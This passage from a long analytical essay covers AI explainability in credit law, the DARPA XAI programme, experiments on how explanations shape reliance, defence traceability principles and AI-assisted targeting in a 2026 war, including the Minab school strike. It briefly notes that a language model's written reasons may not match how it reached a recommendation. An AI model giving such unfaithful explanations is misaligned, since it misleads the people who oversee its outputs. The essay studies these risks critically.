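Pathak describes a year of results from an unnamed company's fraud detection system, which processed 50,000 transactions a day. Each week the company scored a sample of 500 decisions. An explanation needed a quality score of at least 0.75, or 0.90 for transactions above $10,000, and the system failed if more than 25% of decisions fell short. The company set these thresholds in a four-week consultation with its compliance, technical and business teams and outside lawyers, with no customers listed among the participants.

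An auditor could apply this test, since it specifies the sample, the calculation and the limit. It also checks high-value transactions separately, which is useful because 62% of them lacked a good enough explanation, compared with only 23% across the whole system.

However, the quality score does not show that an explanation is true. Eight inputs can cover most of a SHAP explanation even when that explanation is misleading. SHAP and LIME can also agree and both be wrong. A company could improve its result by lowering the thresholds, without explaining anything better.

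The case study is also weaker evidence than Pathak suggests. Pathak reports that the score rose by 0.008 a week and that this trend predicted the system's failure six months in advance. But the published figures rise from 0.11 in week 1 to 0.23 in week 52, or only about 0.002 a week. The final figure is below the limit of 0.25, so the system had not failed the overall test when the auditors came, though it had failed the separate check on large transactions from week 39 onwards.

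Pathak presents TRACE as a way to comply with Article 13 and writes that enforcement of the article began on 2 August 2026, but the amendment had postponed enforcement by then. Article 13 may not cover the system anyway, because Annex III's entry on credit scoring excludes AI that detects financial fraud.

### Why better tests may not be enough

Some critics doubt that better measurement would help the people who receive explanations. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues cite research in which people complied more readily with a computer's request when it came with an empty justification. They also cite a review of several hundred papers that found growing interest in explanations that increase trust or persuade users, while work on transparency had levelled off. If an auditor tested whether an explanation was "meaningful" by asking recipients how satisfied they were, a persuasive but false explanation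 could pass.

Wasserman Rozen and colleagues conclude that a right to explanation could sometimes do more harm than good, and concede that they have no alternative yet. Their argument is a good reason not to measure satisfaction. It is less convincing against a test of whether recipients can find a mistake in their own case, because a misleading explanation would make the mistake harder to find.

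Explanations could also undermine the human oversight that Article 14 requires. Nannini, in *Habemus a Right to an Explanation*, reports research on the AI Act which found that explanations may make people rely too much on a system's suggestions. A loan officer who sees a chart beside a score may be less likely to question it. A provider that added the chart to comply with Article 13 would then have weakened oversight under Article 14. An auditor could test for this by giving loan officers some deliberately wrong scores, with and without the chart, and comparing how many they reject.

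### Leaving the meaning to the courts

Vague wording can be a deliberate choice. Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a speed limit of 50 km/h, from standards, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care. People know in advance what a rule requires, but it can be wrong for unusual cases, and people can comply with it while defeating its purpose. A standard lets a court consider the circumstances. The AI Act covers uses as different as exam marking and the sorting of emergency calls, and explanation methods change quickly, so a detailed rule could suit only some uses or soon be out of date.

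In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the Court of Justice used the purpose of the GDPR to define more precisely what "meaningful information" requires. BEUC, the federation of European consumer organisations, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the same approach applies to Article 86 of the AI Act. An explanation would then have to give people enough information to tell whether someone had broken the law, for instance by using a high-risk system without effective human oversight.

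The argument is plausible, although the two laws are worded differently. The GDPR refers to information about "the logic involved", while Article 86 of the AI Act refers to the system's role and the decision's main elements. A court might conclude that the AI Act requires less detail about the calculation but more about how the human decision-maker used it.

Waiting for courts is also slow. The GDPR had applied for almost seven years before the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, and until then companies could defend much thinner explanations. BEUC therefore wants official guidelines and warns that without them the right could become a formality. It also wants companies to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons promptly if they refuse to explain one. The amended Act requires the Commission to write guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, including 13 and 14, but not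 on Article 86.

Precise rules make most sense where companies make many similar decisions, as in consumer credit, because writing a rule once saves the effort of interpreting a vague standard in every dispute. The American requirement that lenders list the principal reasons for refusing credit is one such rule.

### Testing the system instead

Another proposal is to rely less on individual explanations and more on audits. Nannini describes scholars who favour impact assessments, outside audits and safeguards throughout a system's development. This would move the burden from refused applicants to experts who can inspect the model, and would avoid the need to tailor an explanation to every decision. But regulators may lack the expertise for this work, and EU countries differ in their money and technical skill.

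The AI Act already provides some of the access that auditors need. Under the amended Article 77, bodies that protect fundamental rights, including those that deal with discrimination, can obtain a system's documentation through the national market surveillance authority. They could discover that recruitment software rejects older applicants more often, which an explanation of a single decision would not reveal. But an audit of the whole system would probably miss an error in one applicant's file, such as a stranger's late payments, so individuals still need to see their own data and the reasons for the decision.

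Auditors could also test the explanations themselves, for instance by taking a sample of the counterfactuals a bank has given to refused applicants and rerunning its model with the stated changes. If the model still refused many of those applicants, the bank could hardly call its explanations clear and meaningful.

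## Explainability in defence: the DARPA programme and the NATO principle

The EU's AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes. Armed forces instead follow principles that their own governments and alliances have adopted. They have also funded a good deal of the research on explainable AI. A programme at DARPA, the Pentagon agency that funds high-risk research, gave the field much of its prominence. DARPA wanted explanations to help people make better decisions with AI, whereas credit laws do not require explanations to serve that purpose.

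### What DARPA wanted explanations to do

DARPA called for proposals in August 2016, and the research ran from May 2017 to 2021. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, describe the goal as AI systems that end users can understand and "appropriately" trust. An explanation that makes people trust a system when it is wrong would therefore count as a failure. The intended users were people such as an intelligence analyst deciding whether to investigate activity that a system has flagged, rather than engineers.

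DARPA (2025) has put online its slides for potential contractors, which list what a user should be able to say, including "I understand why", "I know when you fail" and "I know when to trust you". An American lender that refuses credit only has to give the reasons for that decision, whereas DARPA also wanted users to know how the system would behave in future.

Eleven teams developed explainable systems, and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides by Turek, the programme's second manager, describes three technical approaches. Some teams built interpretable models. Others modified neural networks to learn features people could recognise, or to produce explanations along with their predictions. The third approach was to experiment on a finished model from outside and build a simpler model that imitates it, as LIME does.

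The Naval Research Laboratory ran the evaluation. DARPA had planned to give the teams common problems, but decided it would learn more from a wide range of tasks. This made the methods harder to compare, so the evaluators concentrated on the quality of each team's experiments, scoring whether the task, participants, hypothesis and analysis were sound.

About 12,700 people took part in these experiments, 1,900 of them with a researcher guiding them. Turek draws the following lessons.

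- Users preferred systems that explained their decisions.
- Explanations improved users' performance only if the task was hard enough for them to need help.
- Explanations were more helpful when the AI was wrong, and especially valuable in unusual cases.
- The mental effort of interpreting an explanation could make performance worse.
- Letting users give the system advice increased their trust much more than explanations alone.

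People's preference for a system and trust in it do not show that they made better decisions. In one of the medical studies, a team from Rutgers University and GE Healthcare built a system that explained its diagnoses of collapsed lungs by showing radiologists similar images it had learned from. The radiologists became better at predicting the algorithm's answer than at predicting the patient's condition. This met DARPA's aim of making a system's behaviour predictable, but a doctor who can predict an algorithm's answer may still not know whether it is right.

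Explanation techniques also helped developers make models more accurate, although DARPA had assumed that the most accurate models would be the hardest to explain. A technique called guided zoom, which checks whether a network is using the right part of an image, raised accuracy from 87.5% to 88.9% in distinguishing similar aircraft and from 82.3% to 85.0% in distinguishing birds.

Other parts of the programme were less successful. The psychology team was supposed to produce a computational model of explanation but produced only descriptive ones. In *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) report that, in their team's experience, people form "fantastically wrong mental models" of AI systems and are slow to give them up. They also found that many systems that seemed to perform well were too brittle to explain. When the programme ended, its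 managers concluded that no single solution would suit all users, because they need different explanations, and that the field still lacked well-established measures of whether an explanation works.

### More agreement without more accuracy

Many earlier experiments had found that people made more accurate decisions when an AI explained its advice. In the studies that Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) reviewed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts*, the AI alone was more accurate than people were, with or without its help. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and the two together 75%. An explanation could raise accuracy in such an experiment just by persuading people to agree with the AI more often.

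Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive, or to answer 20 logic questions from the law school admission test. The AI was right about 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Workers who judged reviews earned an extra bonus for getting more than 90% right, which they could not do by copying the AI.

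Some workers had no help. Others saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and the rest saw an explanation as well. For reviews, LIME highlighted the words that most influenced the AI. For the logic questions, a researcher wrote short arguments because no automated method produced reasonable ones. The results for the beer reviews follow.

| Who decided | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Worker alone | 82% |
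| AI alone | 84% |
| Worker who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence | 89% |
| Worker who also saw an explanation of the recommendation | 88% |

Workers and the AI did better together than either did alone, but adding the explanation did not help. Accuracy fell from 89% to 88% with the explanation, a drop that could easily be chance, and the other two tasks also showed no significant benefit. For some of the reviews, a researcher chose the highlighted phrases by hand to improve the explanations, but accuracy still did not rise significantly.

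Two effects cancelled each other out in the averages. Explanations made workers more likely to accept the AI's advice, which helped when the advice was right and hurt when it was wrong. In an invented example, an AI answers 84 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Without explanations, people accept 90% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. With explanations, they accept 93% of the right answers and 55% of the wrong ones. In both cases, they end up with about 85 correct answers.

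| Result per 100 questions | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 75.6 | 78.1 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 9.6 | 7.2 |
| **Correct decisions** | **85.2** | **85.3** |
| Right advice rejected | 8.4 | 5.9 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 6.4 | 8.8 |

Accuracy is almost the same, but the errors are different, so an armed force that measured only average accuracy would miss the change. The kind of error hardly matters for beer reviews, but if the question is whether a vehicle is a missile launcher, rejecting correct advice could let a launcher escape, and accepting wrong advice could lead to the destruction of a bus.

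Bansal and colleagues tried to limit the harm by also showing workers the argument for the second most likely answer whenever the AI was unsure. This made workers less inclined to agree with doubtful advice, but not significantly more accurate.

The workers' opinions were more favourable. For beer reviews, 70% of those who saw the hand-chosen version of these explanations called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. A developer relying on satisfaction surveys might well have concluded that the explanations worked.

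These results seem to contradict Turek's lesson that explanations help more when the AI is wrong. The book reviews may partly resolve the contradiction. When the AI misjudged a review, explaining its choice raised accuracy by 5% compared with showing only its confidence. Most people could judge those reviews correctly without help, so the AI's errors may have been obvious enough to make workers wary of it. Explanations may therefore expose errors that users can recognise but make other errors more convincing. Targeting staff who cannot see the ground for themselves will often face errors they cannot recognise.

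### Experiments with written explanations and with experts

Language models can now write fluent explanations of their predictions. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these work better than highlighted words. Its lead author works at the US Army Research Laboratory, but the 320 participants were members of the public recruited online. They predicted whether a student would pass a course or whether a person's income was above a certain level. Each made 20 predictions with advice from GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that was right about 67% to 76% of the time.

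A quarter of the participants saw only the model's prediction. The rest also saw an explanation written in a neutral, a persuasive or an extremely persuasive style. None of the styles significantly changed accuracy, but the explanations made people follow the model more often, whether it was right or wrong. Further analysis suggested that the more persuasive styles may also have slowed people down and made it harder to tell right predictions from wrong ones, although Marusich and colleagues treat this as exploratory.

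Explanations may be more useful to experts. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) tested heat maps with factory workers who inspected electronic products and radiologists who examined chest X-rays. Both groups performed better with the heat maps than with the AI's prediction alone. A heat map shows experienced inspectors where to look on the image, and they can see whether there is a defect. A reader who learns that a student's study time influenced a prediction has no similar evidence to examine.

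*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) also finds that the value of AI support depends on the task. It recommends measuring whether people recover from the AI's errors as well as how confident they feel. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI* (2025), a meta-analysis, describes a study in which explanations raised trust in false claims more than in true ones. A defence ministry therefore cannot assume an explanation method that worked for radiologists will work for intelligence officers.

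### Soldiers who distrust the machine

People debating military AI often assume that soldiers will accept whatever a computer recommends, a tendency called automation bias. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a computer's advice even when it is better than the alternatives.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a study in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, tested how 2,015 Israeli military personnel responded to an algorithm's targeting advice. According to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the two experiments used a detailed replica of a targeting system in military use. Participants were averse to the algorithm's advice, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Explainable features reduced the aversion and, according to the abstract, led to more thoughtful evaluations.

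Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, describes what appears to be the same research, conducted with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike if the information came from human intelligence officers than from an AI system. More detailed information removed the difference. Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

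As in the civilian experiments, people accepted more of the AI's advice when they had more information about it. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much they trusted the AI before and how often it is right. The added information would help officers who reject good advice, but it would cause more mistaken strikes among officers who already approve too much. A smaller gap between human and AI advice cannot show which of these happened.

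The kind of explanation also matters. A reader's comment on Schneier on Security, which refers to the paper's figures, describes the added information as three points of source data for each strike. These data are evidence about the target and don't show how the software weighed that evidence. An officer could use them to question a recommendation without learning anything about the model, but the model might not have relied on them.

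Training may also improve how people rely on algorithms. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public in nine countries. Participants tried to identify a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated, meaning that it more closely matched the quality of the advice.

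Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI may be responsible, but cannot prove it. People who choose West Point may have differed from the public before they arrived, and the answers cadets give in a survey for a little course credit may not reflect how officers would act in combat. The study also did not vary the explanations, so it cannot show whether training works better than explanations.

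Kahn and colleagues also point out that distrust can be as harmful as too much trust. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655. In their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

### What "traceable" requires

The Pentagon funded research on explanations for users, but the principle it adopted mainly requires records and expertise. The wording came from *AI Principles*, published in 2019 by the Defense Innovation Board, an independent committee that advised the Secretary of Defense. It proposed that military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The Pentagon adopted a revised version in February 2020. NATO followed in 2021 and the UK Ministry of Defence in 2022.

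| Text | Principle | Who should understand | What they should understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Innovation Board, 2019 | Traceable | "technical experts" | The technology, how people developed it and how it operates |
| US Department of Defense, 2020 | Traceable | "relevant personnel" | Much the same |
| NATO, 2021 | Explainability and Traceability | Not specified | AI applications, which should be "appropriately understandable and transparent" |
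| UK Ministry of Defence, 2022 | Understanding | "relevant individuals" | AI systems and their outputs |

The Pentagon's change from "technical experts" to "relevant personnel" could extend the principle to commanders and operators. But they would still be expected to understand the technology and its methods, along with auditable data sources and documentation. Only the British text expressly mentions outputs, and even it does not clearly require a reason for each one, since an officer might understand an output by knowing how often outputs of that kind are wrong.

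Suppose an image-recognition network labels a mobile crane as a missile launcher, and an aircraft destroys the crane. A traceable system would let investigators find the image, the version of the network, the data used to train it and the name of the officer who accepted the label. They might discover that the training data contained no cranes. But even with complete records, they might not know which features of the crane led to the mistake.

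The Defense Innovation Board suggested several ways to make AI traceable, and these are more specific than the principle itself. An inspector could check most of them without having to define "explanation".

| Suggested practice | What an inspector could establish | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A datasheet for each dataset | Where the data came from, and what its collectors assumed | How the network uses the data |
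| Logs of access and use | Who used the system, and for what purpose | Whether the user had good reason to trust it |
| Regular tests on hypothetical cases | Whether the system has become biased or brittle | How it will behave in situations nobody thought of |
| Reviews after a deployment | What the system did | Why the network did it |

Small devices used at the front may not have room to store the data needed for reviews after a deployment. The board suggested that this trade-off may need more research.

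The board's document covers explainability under "reliable", as one possible way to verify a system. The board wrote that there "may be a need" for AI that can explain the logic behind a recommendation, and it considered understanding that logic critical for trust, at least in the near term. But it wrote that the level of "explainability or assurance" should depend on the mission, with more required when lives are at stake. The word "or" means that a commander could rely on thorough testing instead of an explanation.

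Under civilian law, a refused borrower can demand reasons from a lender, but none of these principles gives people harmed by a strike a right to an explanation. The board did want some protection for the Pentagon's own staff, such as a way to dispute evaluations made by AI. It cited a case in which Idaho calculated disability benefits with an undisclosed formula. When outsiders examined the formula, they found flawed data and statistical errors.

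NATO's principle has explainability in its title, but its text relies on review methods and procedures, including verification by NATO or individual members, and sets no standard for a good explanation. NATO kept its principles when it revised its AI strategy in July 2024. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons also includes explainability as a relevant factor, according to *Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024).

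### Whether soldiers need explanations

Wood thinks explainability is valuable in military AI but warns against overrating it. Many autonomous weapons contain no AI. Some missiles home in on radar signals, and some ships have guns that fire at incoming objects according to their speed and direction. The crew has to know when such a weapon will and will not work, but Wood argues that they do not need to know why, any more than they need to be able to repair it.

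Wood thinks most other military systems use AI simple enough to explain easily. For the few that are opaque, explanations mainly help the people who design them or investigate their faults. Soldiers need to predict what a system will do and respond accordingly. Wood compares them to the handlers of combat animals, who do not need a full explanation of the animals' behaviour. Wood therefore argues that armed forces should put more effort into building close teams of people and machines, and adds that an explanation may make users less careful by making a system seem less likely to err.

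The experiments support that last warning, since explanations often made people accept wrong advice. The West Point results are also consistent with Wood's emphasis on training. But the argument from missiles does not apply as well to software that recommends targets. A ship's crew can decide in advance where and when to switch on a defensive gun, whereas an officer who receives a recommendation has to decide whether a particular vehicle is a launcher. Knowing that the software is right nine times out of ten helps, but it does not show whether this recommendation is correct.

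For that decision, the officer needs evidence, such as the image, its date and any conflicting reports. An explanation of the network's calculation might also help, for example by showing that the network had responded to a shadow beside the vehicle. But the evidence is easier to check, and the officer can compare it with other sources. A duty to show the evidence behind every recommendation would be more practical than a general duty of explainability, and consistent with much of Wood's argument.

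Predictability also has limits in war. An armed force learns how a system behaves by testing and using it, but enemies change their equipment and tactics, partly to defeat such systems. Operators may be the first to notice when a system begins to fail in a new way, and they could report the problem more usefully if they knew what the system was responding to. Wood would presumably assign the diagnosis to engineers, but they may be far away, and the next recommendation may arrive within minutes.

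Wood also assumes that the people who develop and use military AI are trying to act ethically and lawfully. This is reasonable for isolating what a conscientious soldier needs. But an investigator cannot make the same assumption, and may want records and explanations to find out whether it is true.

### Secrets and deception

Armed forces have a better reason than lenders to keep their models secret. If an enemy learns from an explanation that a network recognises missile launchers mainly by the number of axles, it can disguise its launchers or build decoys. Anyone who understands a model can also predict its behaviour, and commanders want only their own side to be able to do that, so complete openness would conflict with the system's military purpose.

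The need for secrecy justifies restricting who receives an explanation, but not withholding it from everyone. Armed forces already share secrets with people who have the right clearance, so an operator could see which features influenced a recommendation without the enemy seeing them. The defence principles do not require armed forces to publish anything, and the British policy accepts that complete transparency about how each system works is neither desirable nor practicable.

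An enemy may still capture a device or steal its software, along with any explanations stored on it. Secrecy also makes outsiders rely on the armed force's own account, as the judges in Eric Loomis's case had to rely on the developer of COMPAS. An inspector with security clearance from outside the chain of command could compare that account with the records. But NATO's wording allows verification at the national level alone, so an ally might have to rely on another member's assurance about a system they use together.

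### Turning the principles into tests

In 2021 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, published guidelines to help its project teams apply the principles. The guidelines divide the work into planning, development and deployment, with a worksheet for each. A completed worksheet can show that a team considered a question before the system reached its users, but not that an operator understands the system.

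An exercise could test that more directly by giving users some deliberately wrong recommendations, with and without explanations, much as an auditor could test loan officers with wrong scores. The examiners would count the wrong recommendations users accepted separately from the right ones they rejected. They would also need to include unfamiliar equipment and set realistic time limits. If explanations led users to accept more wrong recommendations, the system would fail DARPA's original test of appropriate trust, however much users liked it.

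Such an exercise would measure how useful the explanations are, not whether they are true. NIST has a separate principle of explanation accuracy, but none of the four defence texts contains an equivalent. To check accuracy, engineers would need something like a deletion test, in which they edit the axles out of the image and see whether the network still labels the vehicle a launcher. They could do this before deployment and repeat it afterwards on recorded cases, if someone had kept the image and the exact version of the network.

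## AI-nominated targets in the 2026 war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and American forces chose many of their targets with the help of AI. By the White House's count, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). One missile strike on the first morning hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. The Pentagon's AI principles call for personnel to understand the systems they use, but they do not specify what an officer should know about a recommended target before approving a strike on it.

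### The Maven Smart System

The main targeting software was the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to search drone footage with computer vision. The current system combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. Klare reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described it in March as a replacement for eight or nine separate systems. When a commander selects a target on the screen, the software identifies the unit best placed to attack it and proposes a direction of attack and suitable munitions.

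Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, became part of Maven in late 2024. Accounts of its role differ. According to Klare, commanders could use the combined system to list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. Washington Post reporting in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) likewise describes Maven suggesting targets, supplying coordinates and setting priorities before the war. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes a smaller role for Claude, scanning and summarising documents for Maven. The accounts are compatible if Maven produced the lists and Claude supplied some of the information behind them.

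Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The government has since barred the company from military work and recruited others, including OpenAI, to take over.

There is little public evidence of how accurate Maven is. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%. These figures are old, and they measure how well Maven recognises objects in images. Fixed sites that analysts entered in a database years ago raise a different problem, because the entry may be out of date even when the image is clear.

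### One nomination, from sensor data to approval

The table below traces a fixed target that planners choose in advance through the process that Klare, Albergotti and the Washington Post describe. The third column lists suggestions for what an explanation could contain at each stage.

| Stage | Who receives the information, and how much time they have | What an explanation could contain |
|---|---|---|
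| An intelligence agency records the site in a database | Analysts, over months or years | Who classified the site, from what evidence and when |
| Maven combines the record with data from sensors | Analysts and planners, within minutes | Which sources support the classification and which conflict with it |
| Maven recommends and ranks the site | Planners, in minutes for work that once took hours | Why the site ranks above others |
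| Reviewers and military lawyers check it | Reviewers, in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike | What has changed at the site, and who uses it now |
| A commander approves the strike | Usually a three-star officer, in a time that is not public | The main evidence, the doubts and the expected civilian harm |
| Investigators examine the result | The military and outside bodies, over months | The complete record of the earlier stages |

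None of these accounts describes what reasons, if any, appear on the screen beside a recommended target. Because the approval stage involves people as well as software, a commander could in principle ask the staff for more explanation, but the time available to ask depends on the number of targets.

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). That rate, about one every 86 seconds, does not show how long each target was reviewed, because the Israeli military has said that the two countries spent "thousands of hours" preparing their lists, and many reviewers can work at once. The greater danger with such lists is that they are out of date. Three people familiar with American vetting told the Washington Post that older targets may not have been rechecked because of the campaign's speed and scale.

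Even a low error rate matters at this scale. If 1% of 13,000 proposed targets were civilian sites, the list would contain 130 mistakes before review. Reviewers who caught nine out of ten would leave 13 on the list, while rushed reviewers who caught only half would leave 65. These figures are invented, but they show why an average accuracy of 99% would not be reassuring without a separate measure of how many errors reviewers catch.

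### What the law requires of the person who approves

The main treaty rules on targeting are in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified it, but its basic rules bind them as customary law. These rules require the person who approves an attack to make several judgments, each of which requires different information.

| Rule | What the officer has to decide | What would help most |
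|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Whether the target is a military objective | The source and date of each fact, and any sign of civilian use |
| Proportionality | Whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage | An estimate of who will be nearby at that hour, and what destroying the target would achieve |
| Precautions | Whether further checks are feasible, and whether another target, time or weapon would cause less harm | A list of checks that nobody has made, and the alternatives |

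The protocol also requires an attacker to presume that the enemy is not using a school or a home for military purposes if this is unclear. The Pentagon long disputed that customary international law required this presumption, but in 2023 it revised its law of war manual to tell commanders to presume that people and objects are civilian unless the available information indicates otherwise.

Courts judge commanders by what they could know at the time. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of needlessly devastating northern Norway. He had wrongly but honestly believed that Soviet troops were close behind him. The rule protects officers who make reasonable mistakes, but the duty of precaution still requires them to do everything feasible to verify a target.

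AI may make that duty more demanding. If software can compare a new satellite image with an old one in seconds, a commander who has it can hardly claim there was no time to check, and has less excuse for relying on an old record than one who would have had to send an analyst to an archive.

For all three rules, evidence about the target is more useful than an explanation of how the model scored it. A feature attribution might show an officer that a database entry contributed 70% of a site's score, but not that the entry is ten years old. A confidence score of 95% can also mislead, since it may mean that a building closely resembles a barracks, whether or not soldiers still live there.

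Knowing a model's internal reasons is more useful when the model itself classifies the target, as in the earlier example of a network that responds to a shadow beside a vehicle. A language model can also write out reasons for a recommendation, but they may not match how it reached the recommendation.

### The strike on the school

At least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab on the morning of 28 February, as teachers were calling parents to collect their children. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian casualties, has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or under. A UN fact-finding mission gave the same totals and attributed the attack to the United States, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media had earlier reported at least 175 deaths.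 Airwars notes that, as of June, the American military had not officially admitted harming civilians and had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a nearby base.

The school building had once been part of a naval base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC). Satellite images show that a wall had separated it from the base since 2015, and that it had its own entrance soon afterwards and a play area by 2017. The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* reports that the school had also had a website for years. American records still listed the site as an IRGC facility. Officers at US Central Command created the strike coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to Futurism's summary of a New York Times account of a preliminary inquiry.

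At least some analysts had noticed the changes. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, summarizes a Bloomberg investigation in which officials said this information never reached the main targeting database. Erfan (2026), who summarizes the same investigation in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, writes that one analyst spotted the changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to that database. Erfan's headline overstates the findings it describes, which also include old intelligence and staff cuts.

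In early reports, Albergotti's sources blamed the people who compile target lists for the mistake, and officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. But people involved in the Pentagon's internal review later told Bloomberg that Maven had included the school among the sites it recommended for the first day, and that some Central Command staff had trusted its recommendations too much. According to Erfan's summary, some had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence.

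These accounts can both be true. People may have failed to correct a record, Maven may have repeated it, and other people may have trusted it more because it came from Maven. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike.

Several important facts remain unknown to the public:

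- who approved the school as a target
- whether it was already on an American target list before Maven recommended it
- whether Claude processed any information about it
- what the officers who reviewed it could see about the age of the record
- whether anyone asked for a computer comparison of old and new satellite images.

The Pentagon's report could answer some of these questions, but the Pentagon had not published it by 23 October. Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections in November. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, but this was not a finding of the inquiry.

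If Bloomberg's account is right, even a perfectly faithful explanation of Maven's recommendation might not have prevented the strike on the school. The explanation could have been that the military database listed the site as an IRGC facility. An officer would have found this convincing, and it would have accurately described the system's reasoning, even though the building was full of children. The date the entry was last confirmed would have been more useful, and the analyst's 2019 note more useful still. Providing this information is a matter of traceability and doesn't require anyone to understand how a neural network works.

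Human Rights Watch (2026) called the attack unlawful. Amnesty International found that guided weapons had hit the school directly, along with 12 structures in the neighbouring compound, and saw this as a sign that American forces had failed to take feasible precautions (*Those responsible for deadly and unlawful US strike on school* (2026)). The UN mission went further and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Lawyers disagree about whether that crime requires intent to hit a civilian object or recklessness is enough. Under either standard, records of what the officers saw and asked would be essential evidence.

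A different kind of check, mapping where civilians were before the attack, might have caught the error. The Pentagon began a programme in 2022 to reduce civilian harm, which called for such mapping. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. Bloomberg found that no civilian-harm specialist had assessed the school site before the strike. According to Erfan's summary, the team responsible for the region had shrunk from ten people to one.

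American forces also made fatal mistakes before they used such software. Lawfare cites a 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people and a 2021 strike that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. These cases make it harder to treat AI as the root of the problem, but they do not show whether AI made this mistake more likely.

### The earlier dispute over Lavender

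Israel's war in Gaza had already raised the question of how much human review accomplishes when software proposes the targets. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, that six Israeli intelligence officers had described a program called Lavender, which rated how likely people in Gaza were to be militants. They said that early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000 people.

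According to these officers, the army approved wide use of Lavender after a sample check found it to be right about 90% of the time. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The officers also said nobody required them to examine the intelligence behind a rating. If the 10% error rate applied to all 37,000 people, about 3,700 would have had no real connection to a militant group.

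The Israeli army denied this account and said that it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that it met the legal requirements.

If the officers' account is accurate, the model's reasons would have mattered more in Gaza than they probably did in Minab. The officers said Lavender inferred a person's status from patterns in surveillance data, so there might have been no old record for an analyst to correct. An explanation could have shown that a man's rating depended on a phone that had once belonged to someone else. But an officer with 20 seconds could not have investigated that, so officers would also have needed more time.

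### Whether approval amounts to control

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said in March that humans would always decide what to shoot and when, while AI tools could reduce work that had taken hours or days to seconds. These two claims may conflict if people used to notice mistakes during the time now saved.

*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told a congressional hearing on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House similarly told a newspaper she feared that approval could become "a mere formality" because people rely on the machine's output. This outcome is not inevitable, since the soldiers in the Israeli experiments were reluctant to trust an algorithm, but the Bloomberg account suggests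 that it can happen in a real campaign.

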